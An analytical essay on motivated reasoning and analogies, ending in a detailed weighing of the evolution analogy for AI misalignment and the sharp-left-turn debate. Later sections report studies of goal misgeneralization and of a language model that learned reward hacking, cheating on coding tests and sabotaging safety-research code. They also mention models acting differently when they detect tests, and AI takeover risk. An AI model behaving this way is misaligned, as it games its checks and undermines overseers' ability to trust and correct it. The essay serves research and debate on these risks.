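*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) examined how people treat arguments they disbelieve. In the study, 54 University of Michigan students read 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should stay because an executed person will never commit another crime. The students rated how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and the instructions stressed that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion.

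On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own beliefs about half as strong as arguments for them, and spent longer reading the opposing arguments. They then had three minutes per issue to write their thoughts about one of the conclusions. When they disagreed with the conclusion, they usually wrote more, and most of it was an attempt to refute the conclusion.

The effect didn't appear for executing murderers under 16 or for random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these issues, so they had less reason to defend their views. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, but it gets some support from their second experiment, in which 85 students at Brown University judged a single argument against the death penalty. Those who disagreed with it wrote 5.21 thoughts on average, compared with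 3.45 for those who agreed. Students who disagreed and felt strongly about the issue produced the most refutations, but they often repeated themselves. In the first experiment, for instance, one student wrote that gay couples can provide as much care as other couples, and then that they can provide as much monitoring and money.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) also found that people argue against arguments that contradict their views and uncritically accept those that support them. Their views grew stronger as a result, most of all among people who already had strong opinions and knew the most about politics, so knowing a lot about a subject doesn't seem to prevent this bias.

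### A newspaper or a telephone system

The experiment closest to a dispute about AI dates from the early years of the public internet. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to judge an invented lawsuit. An investor called Smith had posted a negative message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest went bankrupt and sued him for libel. Libel law covers newspapers but not telephone systems, so Quest's lawyers compared the internet to a newspaper and Smith's lawyers compared it to a telephone system.

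The students had rated both comparisons on a scale from −5 to 5 before they heard about the lawsuit. In the main analysis of 48 students, 26 later decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Both groups had at first mildly favoured both comparisons, with averages between 0.82 and 1.12. Afterwards, each group favoured the comparison that supported its verdict and rated the other one negatively. The correlation between the two ratings went from 0.28 to −0.65. In the meantime, all the students had read the same arguments for both comparisons.

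To test whether the students reached a verdict first and then adjusted their reasons to fit, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked for their ratings while they waited. The ratings had already shifted. Some students may have privately made up their minds, since they had also said which way they were leaning, but six of the 30 later changed sides. People's view of a comparison therefore probably changes while they are still deciding.

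A further experiment changed the students' verdicts directly. Of 64 students, half read that Smith had a history of honest criticism, and half that he had a history of harming companies. In the first group, 28 percent decided for Quest, compared with 78 percent in the second. Smith's character has no bearing on whether his message caused the bankruptcy, but students who read the unflattering version were more likely to think it did. Their ratings of the two analogies also moved in the expected direction, but this change could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The evidence that a preferred verdict changes people's choice of analogy is therefore mostly correlational.

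Students who had come to see the internet as a newspaper also tended to see it that way in a second lawsuit, about employees' bonuses (a correlation of 0.45). Someone who adopts the nuclear comparison in an argument about AI treaties may likewise apply it to a question about open-source software without checking whether it fits there.

### Korea and Vietnam

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong describes a case with far higher stakes in *Analogies at War* (1992). In 1964 and 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers had to decide whether American troops should fight in Vietnam. Many of them thought of the Korean War, in which American-led forces had stopped the communist North from conquering the South.

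In a long memorandum in October 1964, George Ball, the under secretary of state, listed differences between the Korean and Vietnam wars. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and the help of many other countries. South Korea had a stable government and a population willing to fight, while South Vietnam's governments kept falling and its people were tired after years of war. North Korea had invaded openly, whereas North Vietnam was sending in fighters gradually, and much of the world saw the conflict there as an internal rebellion.

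At least two of these differences are relevant. The Korean precedent suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam. They had saved South Korea by driving an invading army back across a border, but guerrillas who live among the population have no border to be driven back across. A weak government in the South would also have trouble holding whatever the Americans won. The lack of a United Nations mandate mattered less to this conclusion, since it affected foreign support more than success on the battlefield.

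Ball's colleagues set his list aside and kept using the comparison. Khong's psychological explanation is that once people understand a situation through an analogy, they notice what fits it and discount what doesn't. But Ball's colleagues did see differences when the comparison was his. Ball thought the better precedent was France, which had lost its own war in Vietnam after the defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memorandum on how France's position had differed from America's. For example, France had been fighting a colonial war and its public was deeply divided.

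Bundy gave reasons for the differences he cited, as Ball did, so this exchange alone doesn't prove that Bundy was biased. Some officials may have accepted Ball's points but thought that abandoning an ally would be worse than a difficult war. Historians can't rerun the decision with the conclusions reversed, which is why the experiments are useful.

### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 American participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was the same except for whether it suited their politics. For instance, Democrats and Republicans both liked a welfare policy more when they read that their own party supported it. The average correlation between the rating and whether the information was welcome was 0.245, and nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives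 (0.255). The overall average corresponds to roughly a 64 percent chance that a randomly chosen rating of welcome information is higher than one of unwelcome information, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that people in these experiments may be acting rationally. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), a reply by Ditto and his colleagues, summarizes their argument that people may be using what they already believe to judge new information, as they should under Bayes' theorem.

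A calculation shows why the objection is serious. Suppose half of all studies are flawed. Sound studies always get the right answer, and flawed ones are equally likely to give either answer. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder reads a study that finds it does. For this person, the probability that the study is flawed is

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

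If the study had found no deterrence, the last number would be 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the probability would be about 0.36. This person should trust two studies with identical methods to very different degrees. Someone with the opposite belief should trust the other study more, so the ratings in the death penalty experiment don't prove that anyone was irrational.

But by the same calculation, this person's belief in deterrence should still rise from 10 to 25 percent, even though they think the unwelcome study is probably flawed. A second study with the opposite finding would return it to 10 percent. Reading both should not leave them more certain than before, and they can't count flaws they inferred from their belief as new evidence for it.

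Edwards and Smith defend unequal scrutiny in another way, as a sensible use of effort. Let q be the chance that an argument contains a mistake, B the benefit of finding it and e the effort of looking. Looking is worthwhile if

qB > e.

Suppose B is 10 and e is 3. An argument for an unlikely conclusion might have a 60 percent chance of containing a mistake, so the search is worth 6. An argument for a likely conclusion might have a 10 percent chance, so the search is worth only 1. A reader would then check only the first argument. But if an important decision depends on the second argument, B might be 50. The search would then be worth 5, so the reader should check that argument too.

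Neither defence covers everything people did in the experiments. Edwards and Smith doubt that people always reach their beliefs about issues like abortion rationally, and repeating a counterargument doesn't make it stronger. Their students also had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a premise, which doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. In the same way, an AI optimist may have good reasons to expect a mistake in an alarming comparison, but still has to find one before saying that the conclusion doesn't follow.

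### Swapping the conclusion

One check is for the critic to imagine that the precedent had supported the opposite conclusion, and then ask whether the same difference would still be a good reason to reject the comparison.

Suppose someone argues that AI will become safe the way flying did, because engineers will study each accident and prevent it from happening again. A critic who worries about AI points to two differences: aircraft are physical machines while AI is software, and an AI takeover might leave nobody able to learn from it.

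To do the swap, the critic imagines that flying had become more dangerous despite decades of accident investigations, and that someone cited this as a sign that AI will become more dangerous too. The critic then asks whether they would still object that aircraft aren't software. If not, they should drop the objection or explain why the difference weakens only the reassuring argument. An optimist can do the same exercise. If they would have dismissed a bad aviation safety record because aircraft aren't software, they can't ignore that difference now that the record is good.

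The point about takeover also fails the swap, since it wouldn't weaken the imagined alarming argument, but here the critic can explain why. Flying became safer because people survived to study the crashes, and a takeover could prevent that. The difference therefore counts against the reassuring conclusion and, if anything, supports the alarming one.

The swap closely resembles an instruction that psychologists have tested. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that people are biased partly because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They returned to the death penalty materials and told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They told others only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying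 to be fair did. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result. The two experiments had 150 participants in total, a small number for comparing several instructions.

The idea has also worked against anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts drifted less after they had listed reasons why the number was wrong. This suggests that specific reasons against a first impression can help experts, though it doesn't replicate the earlier experiments, because estimating a number is different from judging an argument.

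### Lists, rivals and whole classes

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, recommend making lists before anyone argues about what to do. Officials first sort their beliefs about the present situation into known, unclear and presumed. Then, for each precedent that comes to mind, they list how it resembles the present and how it differs.

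Neustadt and May support this method with case histories, not with a controlled experiment, but the experiments on bias suggest how to use it:

- Make the lists early. The students' view of the newspaper analogy had shifted before they gave a final verdict.
- Keep them in writing. When Holyoak and Simon asked 18 students to recall their original ratings, those who had decided for Smith remembered having been more favourable to his side than they were. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion.
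- Merge entries that repeat one point. "People can copy AI" and "AI can spread quickly" may be a single difference in different words.
- Write next to each difference which part of the link it affects. A list alone would give the United Nations mandate as much space as the guerrillas.

Another check is to set a rival comparison beside each comparison. In 1976, American health officials feared that a new swine flu virus would repeat the pandemic of 1918, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been much milder, and comparing the new virus with those too would have made the range of possible outcomes clearer. But seeing a rival comparison isn't enough to make people fair. Holyoak and Simon's students saw both analogies, and three quarters still finished with high confidence in their verdict. Johnson's advisers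 had Ball's French comparison as well as the Korean one. It may help more to write down the best link for the rival comparison, which is closer to the instruction that worked for Lord and colleagues.

The most demanding check is the one Barnett asked for, a search of the whole class of cases. For Hinton's argument, this would mean collecting every case in which rivals shared a danger and counting how often they agreed. In forecasting tournaments run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, people who took a short course that taught them to look for comparison classes forecast somewhat more accurately. The course also taught other techniques, so the improvement can't be credited to this one alone.

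Lord and colleagues tested their instruction on judgements of studies and personalities, and a comparison with AI may be harder to reverse mentally. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who worry about AI and people who don't, and giving each person one alarming and one reassuring comparison with the same flaw. A random third would try the reversal, another third would list likenesses and differences, and the rest would only read a request to be fair. The most helpful method would leave the smallest gap in how severely people judge the two comparisons, provided they still notice the flaw in both.

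## The evolution comparison examined step by step

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people do not mainly aim to leave as many as they can. They use contraception, and many choose to have one child or none. Some writers infer that AI developers could likewise train a system for one goal and get one with other goals. People have debated this comparison in enough detail for us to examine the link it relies on, the differences critics name, the replies, the relevant experiments and the rival precedents.

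### What the comparison is supposed to show

In 2022 Soares predicted that an AI system would at some point start to generalize well enough to master fields like physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour would prove shallow at the same moment. He called this a "sharp left turn". His central analogy was that selecting apes for reproductive success did not produce humans who think in terms of reproductive success. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he was elaborating on a point Yudkowsky had also made that year.

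Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison again in "You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter four of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They mean the book's title literally. One favourable *Book Review* agrees with the thesis but would put "probably" before "dies".

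The book's online supplement comes closest to stating the link. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior." Neither process checks what the system wants, so any aim that produces the right behaviour during training can survive. In Soares's example, selection gave people a complicated set of tastes in food rather than a wish to eat whatever helps them leave descendants. That is why they like ice cream, and like it better frozen than melted.

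People draw at least three conclusions about AI from this:

- Training *can* produce aims that the developers did not intend.
- Training by present methods will *probably* produce such aims in very capable systems.
- The system's good behaviour will break down *suddenly*, when its capabilities jump.

The book's title also claims that an AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone, but that depends on what such an AI would do, which is a separate question. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't explain why humans haven't eliminated monkeys when doing so might serve human aims better. Even if the objection is good, it doesn't affect any of the three conclusions above.

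### Did evolution miss its target?

Some critics deny that evolution left humans misaligned with spreading their genes. *The evolution argument sucks* argues that most people are "somewhat" aligned with that goal, because they want a future with many people like themselves in it. A participant in the discussion of that essay suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce would have left fewer people alive in 2026, since other human pursuits did so much to increase the population.

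The second point is about results, while the comparison is about aims. A couple who have two children because they love children may pass on their genes very successfully without ever aiming to. That is enough to conclude that training can produce unintended aims.

The first point matters more for the other conclusions. If selection produced people who still want many of the things that help their genes, the comparison with evolution suggests that an AI might also share many of its developers' aims. Someone who thinks this would still end in disaster has to explain why sharing many aims isn't enough. They might say that a very powerful AI would act on the aims it doesn't share, but that is a claim about power and needs its own support.

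### Selection acts on genes, but people learn with their brains

The best-known objection comes from Quintin Pope, one of the optimists Barnett mentioned. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that humans leapt ahead of other animals for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

Natural selection changes a species' genes slightly in each generation. Within a generation, each animal's brain learns constantly, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Humans found a way around this by passing on knowledge through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives

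2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation.

If only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives in culture, culture still accumulates about 126,000 updates for every one made by selection. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times faster. The calculation treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, though he thinks the brain's update is probably better.

AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run that changes the network directly. They don't let a system learn for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the design of the next, as evolution does. Pope thinks AI therefore has no comparable store of wasted learning to release.

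This objection is to the third conclusion, that AI's good behaviour will suddenly break down. If it is right, the cause of the jump is absent in AI's case. The objection includes a mechanism, so the defenders now have to give a reason to reject it.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued reproductive success. We would surely find that history reassuring about AI, so the actual one should worry us at least a little.

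Pope answered in the comments on Mowshowitz's post with an argument about probabilities. Let G be the claim that some general factor makes trained systems leap ahead and lose their alignment, and let H be the human leap. By Bayes' theorem,

P(G | H) ÷ P(¬G | H) = [P(H | G) ÷ P(H | ¬G)] × [P(G) ÷ P(¬G)].

Soares's argument requires P(H | ¬G), the probability of the human leap without a general factor, to be close to 0. Pope thinks it is close to 1, because culture would have produced the leap anyway.

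Suppose P(H | G) is 1 and someone starts by thinking G is 50 percent likely. If P(H | ¬G) is 0.1, the human leap raises the probability of G to 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91 percent. If P(H | ¬G) is 0.9, the probability of G rises only to 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53 percent. Mowshowitz is therefore right that "no evidence" is too strong unless culture made the leap certain. But his thought experiment doesn't show that the evidence is more than negligible, and Pope replied that the history Mowshowitz imagines is nearly impossible.

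Steven Byrnes raised a different objection in the comments on Pope's essay. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, went from nothing to superhuman play in days. The language models of 2023 couldn't keep improving without limit in this way, but Byrnes expected someone to eventually build general systems that could. Pope replied that a system can only teach itself if it is better at judging its outputs than at producing them. Judging is easy in chess, where the rules determine who won, but much harder in most other fields.

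Byrnes's scenario might be right, but it doesn't rely on evolution. Pope also accepts that AI could advance very fast, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both processes closely resemble the way humans teach one another. Pope disagrees about how close the resemblance is, but he mainly argues that shared causes matter rather than the degree of resemblance.

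### What a genome can't hold

The difference between genes and brains also affects the other two conclusions. As *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out, the human genome contains no concept of reproductive success, and people took thousands of years to develop one. Selection therefore had to work through substitutes, such as a taste for sweet food. A language model can define reproductive success and describe what its developers want. If evolution missed its target because the genome couldn't represent it, AI training lacks at least that cause of failure.

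The first of Yudkowsky and Soares's two replies is that a system can understand an aim without adopting it. A model doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people say, or become friendly to imitate friendly people.

Their other reply uses the same difference to argue that AI is *more* likely to go wrong. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, so selection was limited to simple solutions. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and a simple way to build something that looks like a good friend is to build a real one. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly, which leaves room for an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation. It can therefore produce a system that sounds honest without making it care about honesty.

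The larger capacity of AI models therefore makes the intended aim easier to reach, but it also makes more unintended aims possible. Nobody has measured which effect is greater. Critics who say that training will produce the right aim and defenders who say it will produce a wrong one both need a reason to think so. They can't get that reason from evolution, because it didn't have the feature they are now arguing about. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using biological comparisons with care, partly because gradient descent is so different from natural selection.

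### One system or two

People often describe human evolution as a case of training in one environment followed by use in another. Our ancestors evolved without contraception or ice cream, and we behave differently now that we have them. This would be a worrying precedent for an AI system that behaves well in training and then meets new situations.

Pope objects that ancestral and modern humans come from separate training runs on different data. Each person's brain learns over their own lifetime, so someone who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. It's not surprising that ancestral and modern humans turned out differently, and their differences don't show that a single trained system will change its behaviour when its surroundings change.

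This breaks the link in the deployment version of the argument. But Mowshowitz replies that developers also train new systems, with new data and techniques. He asks why anyone should feel better about the next system if a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training.

Pope's description of evolution is right, but Mowshowitz replies with a different conclusion that the description still supports. A genome is something like a recipe for building a learner, and the same recipe had one result on the savannah and another in a modern city. By analogy, a training method that gave good results with one AI model might give bad results with the next, even if each model behaves consistently after its release.

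That is a weaker warning, because developers can examine each new model before they release it. To make the argument as strong as it was originally, a defender would have to explain why the examination would miss the problem. The most plausible reason is that some models behave differently when they detect a test, which researchers can investigate without relying on the comparison to evolution.

### Developers can choose and correct

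The third difference critics cite is that developers decide what data a system learns from, what behaviour to reward and when to intervene. Natural selection involved no such decisions, and it did not correct a person's brain while it was learning to prefer celibacy. In the causal model, supervision is a counteracting cause, and the two sides disagree about its strength.

Pope compares evolution to an invented car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. He writes that other carmakers have nothing to learn from this, since they can easily avoid the mistake. He thinks an AI developer would have to do something equally strange to repeat evolution's failure in the same way. The developer would have to create a learner whose internal goal doesn't mention human values, let it do billions of times more learning than the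 process that shapes it, and then leave it alone.

Mowshowitz answers that selection does supervise human culture. Communities of celibate monks, for example, limited their own growth. This supervision worked fairly well while culture changed slowly, but became less effective as culture sped up. He also doesn't think AI would need a billionfold advantage, because improving faster than its supervisors could respond would be enough.

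To answer this, a critic has to do more than point out that supervision exists. But selection's failure doesn't entitle a defender to assume that supervision will fail too, because selection never had a goal in mind, read anyone's thoughts or changed its methods after a failure. Both sides need evidence about how well developers can correct AI systems that are more capable than today's. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI will have and how closely people will supervise it, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

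### Evidence from AI training

Some of the evidence about AI that Simplicia wanted in *The Standard Analogy* now exists.

In an early example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid the obstacles, but it was pursuing something other than the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

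The agent had no genes and no culture, and it was one system that the researchers trained and then tested in a new environment. The experiment is therefore the kind of case that Pope says human evolution is not. It helps defenders of the first conclusion, that training can produce unintended aims. It also helps the critics, because the failure became much rarer when the researchers varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels. However, the researchers knew which feature to vary, and developers of a more complicated system may not.

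In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a more realistic case, which involved reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for instance by making a program stop before it reaches a test it would fail. The researchers gave a language model information about such tricks and then trained it on coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including sabotaging code for safety research.

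This result helps the defenders more than the CoinRun experiment does, because it involved a language model and the kind of coding tasks that companies use in training. It also shows that unintended behaviour can spread without evolution's two levels of learning. But evolution is a poor explanation of how it spread. In Anthropic's view, the model had learned to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating encouraged the rest. The examples of ice cream and contraception would not have led anyone to predict this in particular.

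The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it showed much less of the other misbehaviour. This method, called inoculation prompting, supports the critics because developers can tell a model why a behaviour is being rewarded, which is impossible in natural selection, and in this experiment doing so changed what the model learned.

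The two experiments were sensible ways to find out whether training can go wrong, but their results cannot be used to estimate how often it does. Langosco and colleagues deliberately placed the coin where it would mislead the agent, and Anthropic chose tasks that the model could cheat on and told it how. Inoculation prompting was also tested under limited conditions. It reduced the kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers knew how to detect, in a model that people could still supervise.

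### Children and dogs

Critics of the evolution comparison often prefer to compare AI training with the way people learn during their lives, or with dog breeding. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a much better guide to AI than evolution, though he adds in a footnote that this is a very low bar. Brains and AI models both learn a great deal by predicting what comes next, and both learn from rewards. Anyone who concludes from this that AI will acquire decent values as children do is assuming that this kind of learning gives children their values.

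In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another possible factor. They guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that this is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. A language model learns to predict people without having a brain like theirs. If sympathy depends on having a similar brain, AI lacks an important cause of it. This is a guess about human prehistory, so it doesn't refute the comparison, but anyone who uses the example of children to predict that AI will have *good* values needs to answer it.

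One possible reply is that developers have an advantage over parents because they can choose what to reward. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* notes that people's brains often reward them for cruelty, lying and cheating, and parents can't change this. But Anthropic's developers chose what to reward, and their model found another way to get the reward. Choosing the reward helps only if it matches what the developers want.

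The same essay instead compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders chose both the goal and the surroundings in which dogs had to behave well. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation. According to the essay, gradient descent should do even better, since it makes targeted changes while breeders have to wait for useful mutations.

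Breeding avoids only one of the three objections to the evolution comparison, the one about choosing and correcting. Breeding still acts on genes, and every puppy then learns with its own brain, so a critic who rejects the evolution comparison for those reasons has to reject the breeding comparison too, or explain why the difference no longer matters. The table shows the results of the same tests for all three precedents.

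| Feature of AI training | Evolution | Learning in a lifetime | Dog breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the learner directly, not through genes | No | Yes | No |
| Someone chooses which behaviour to reward | No | Partly: parents choose some rewards, but not the brain's own | Yes |
| Someone can correct the learner as it learns | No | Yes | Yes, by training each dog |
| The learner may outpace whatever shaped it | Yes | Seldom | No |

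The last row shows why people who worry about AI keep returning to evolution despite its faults. Evolution is the only one of the three in which the learner clearly escaped the process that shaped it. Dogs have never had the chance to act on their aims without people in charge. The essay on breeding acknowledges this problem and describes superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with better owners, who love them and play with them more than people ever could.

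### A verdict on each conclusion

*Training can produce unintended aims.* This conclusion is sound. Evolution was reasonable evidence for it before anyone had seen the effect in AI, and none of the differences critics cite shows that the effect is impossible. The CoinRun agent and Anthropic's model are now better evidence because they come from AI training, so someone who wants to persuade a sceptic could leave evolution out.

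*Training will probably produce such aims in very capable AI.* Evolution doesn't establish this. It is a single case, its failure had at least one cause that AI training lacks, and it involved no attempt to correct the failure. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book contains premises "that aren't fully explained," and the step from "can" to "probably" certainly needs explaining. But the critics haven't shown that unintended aims are unlikely, since dogs and children are no better as evidence about systems more powerful than their makers. The philosopher William MacAskill has put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 40 percent, a wide range that is easier to defend than near-certainty in either direction. To narrow it, researchers would need to examine many ordinary training runs, chosen without regard to outcome, and see whether the rate of unintended aims rises or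 falls as models become more capable.

*Good behaviour will break down suddenly when capabilities jump.* Pope's objection largely succeeds here. Culture explains the human leap well enough that the leap is weak evidence about whether AI will make a similar one. AI might still improve very quickly, and its good behaviour might not last, but the argument for expecting both together has to rest on how AI systems learn, do research and respond to correction.
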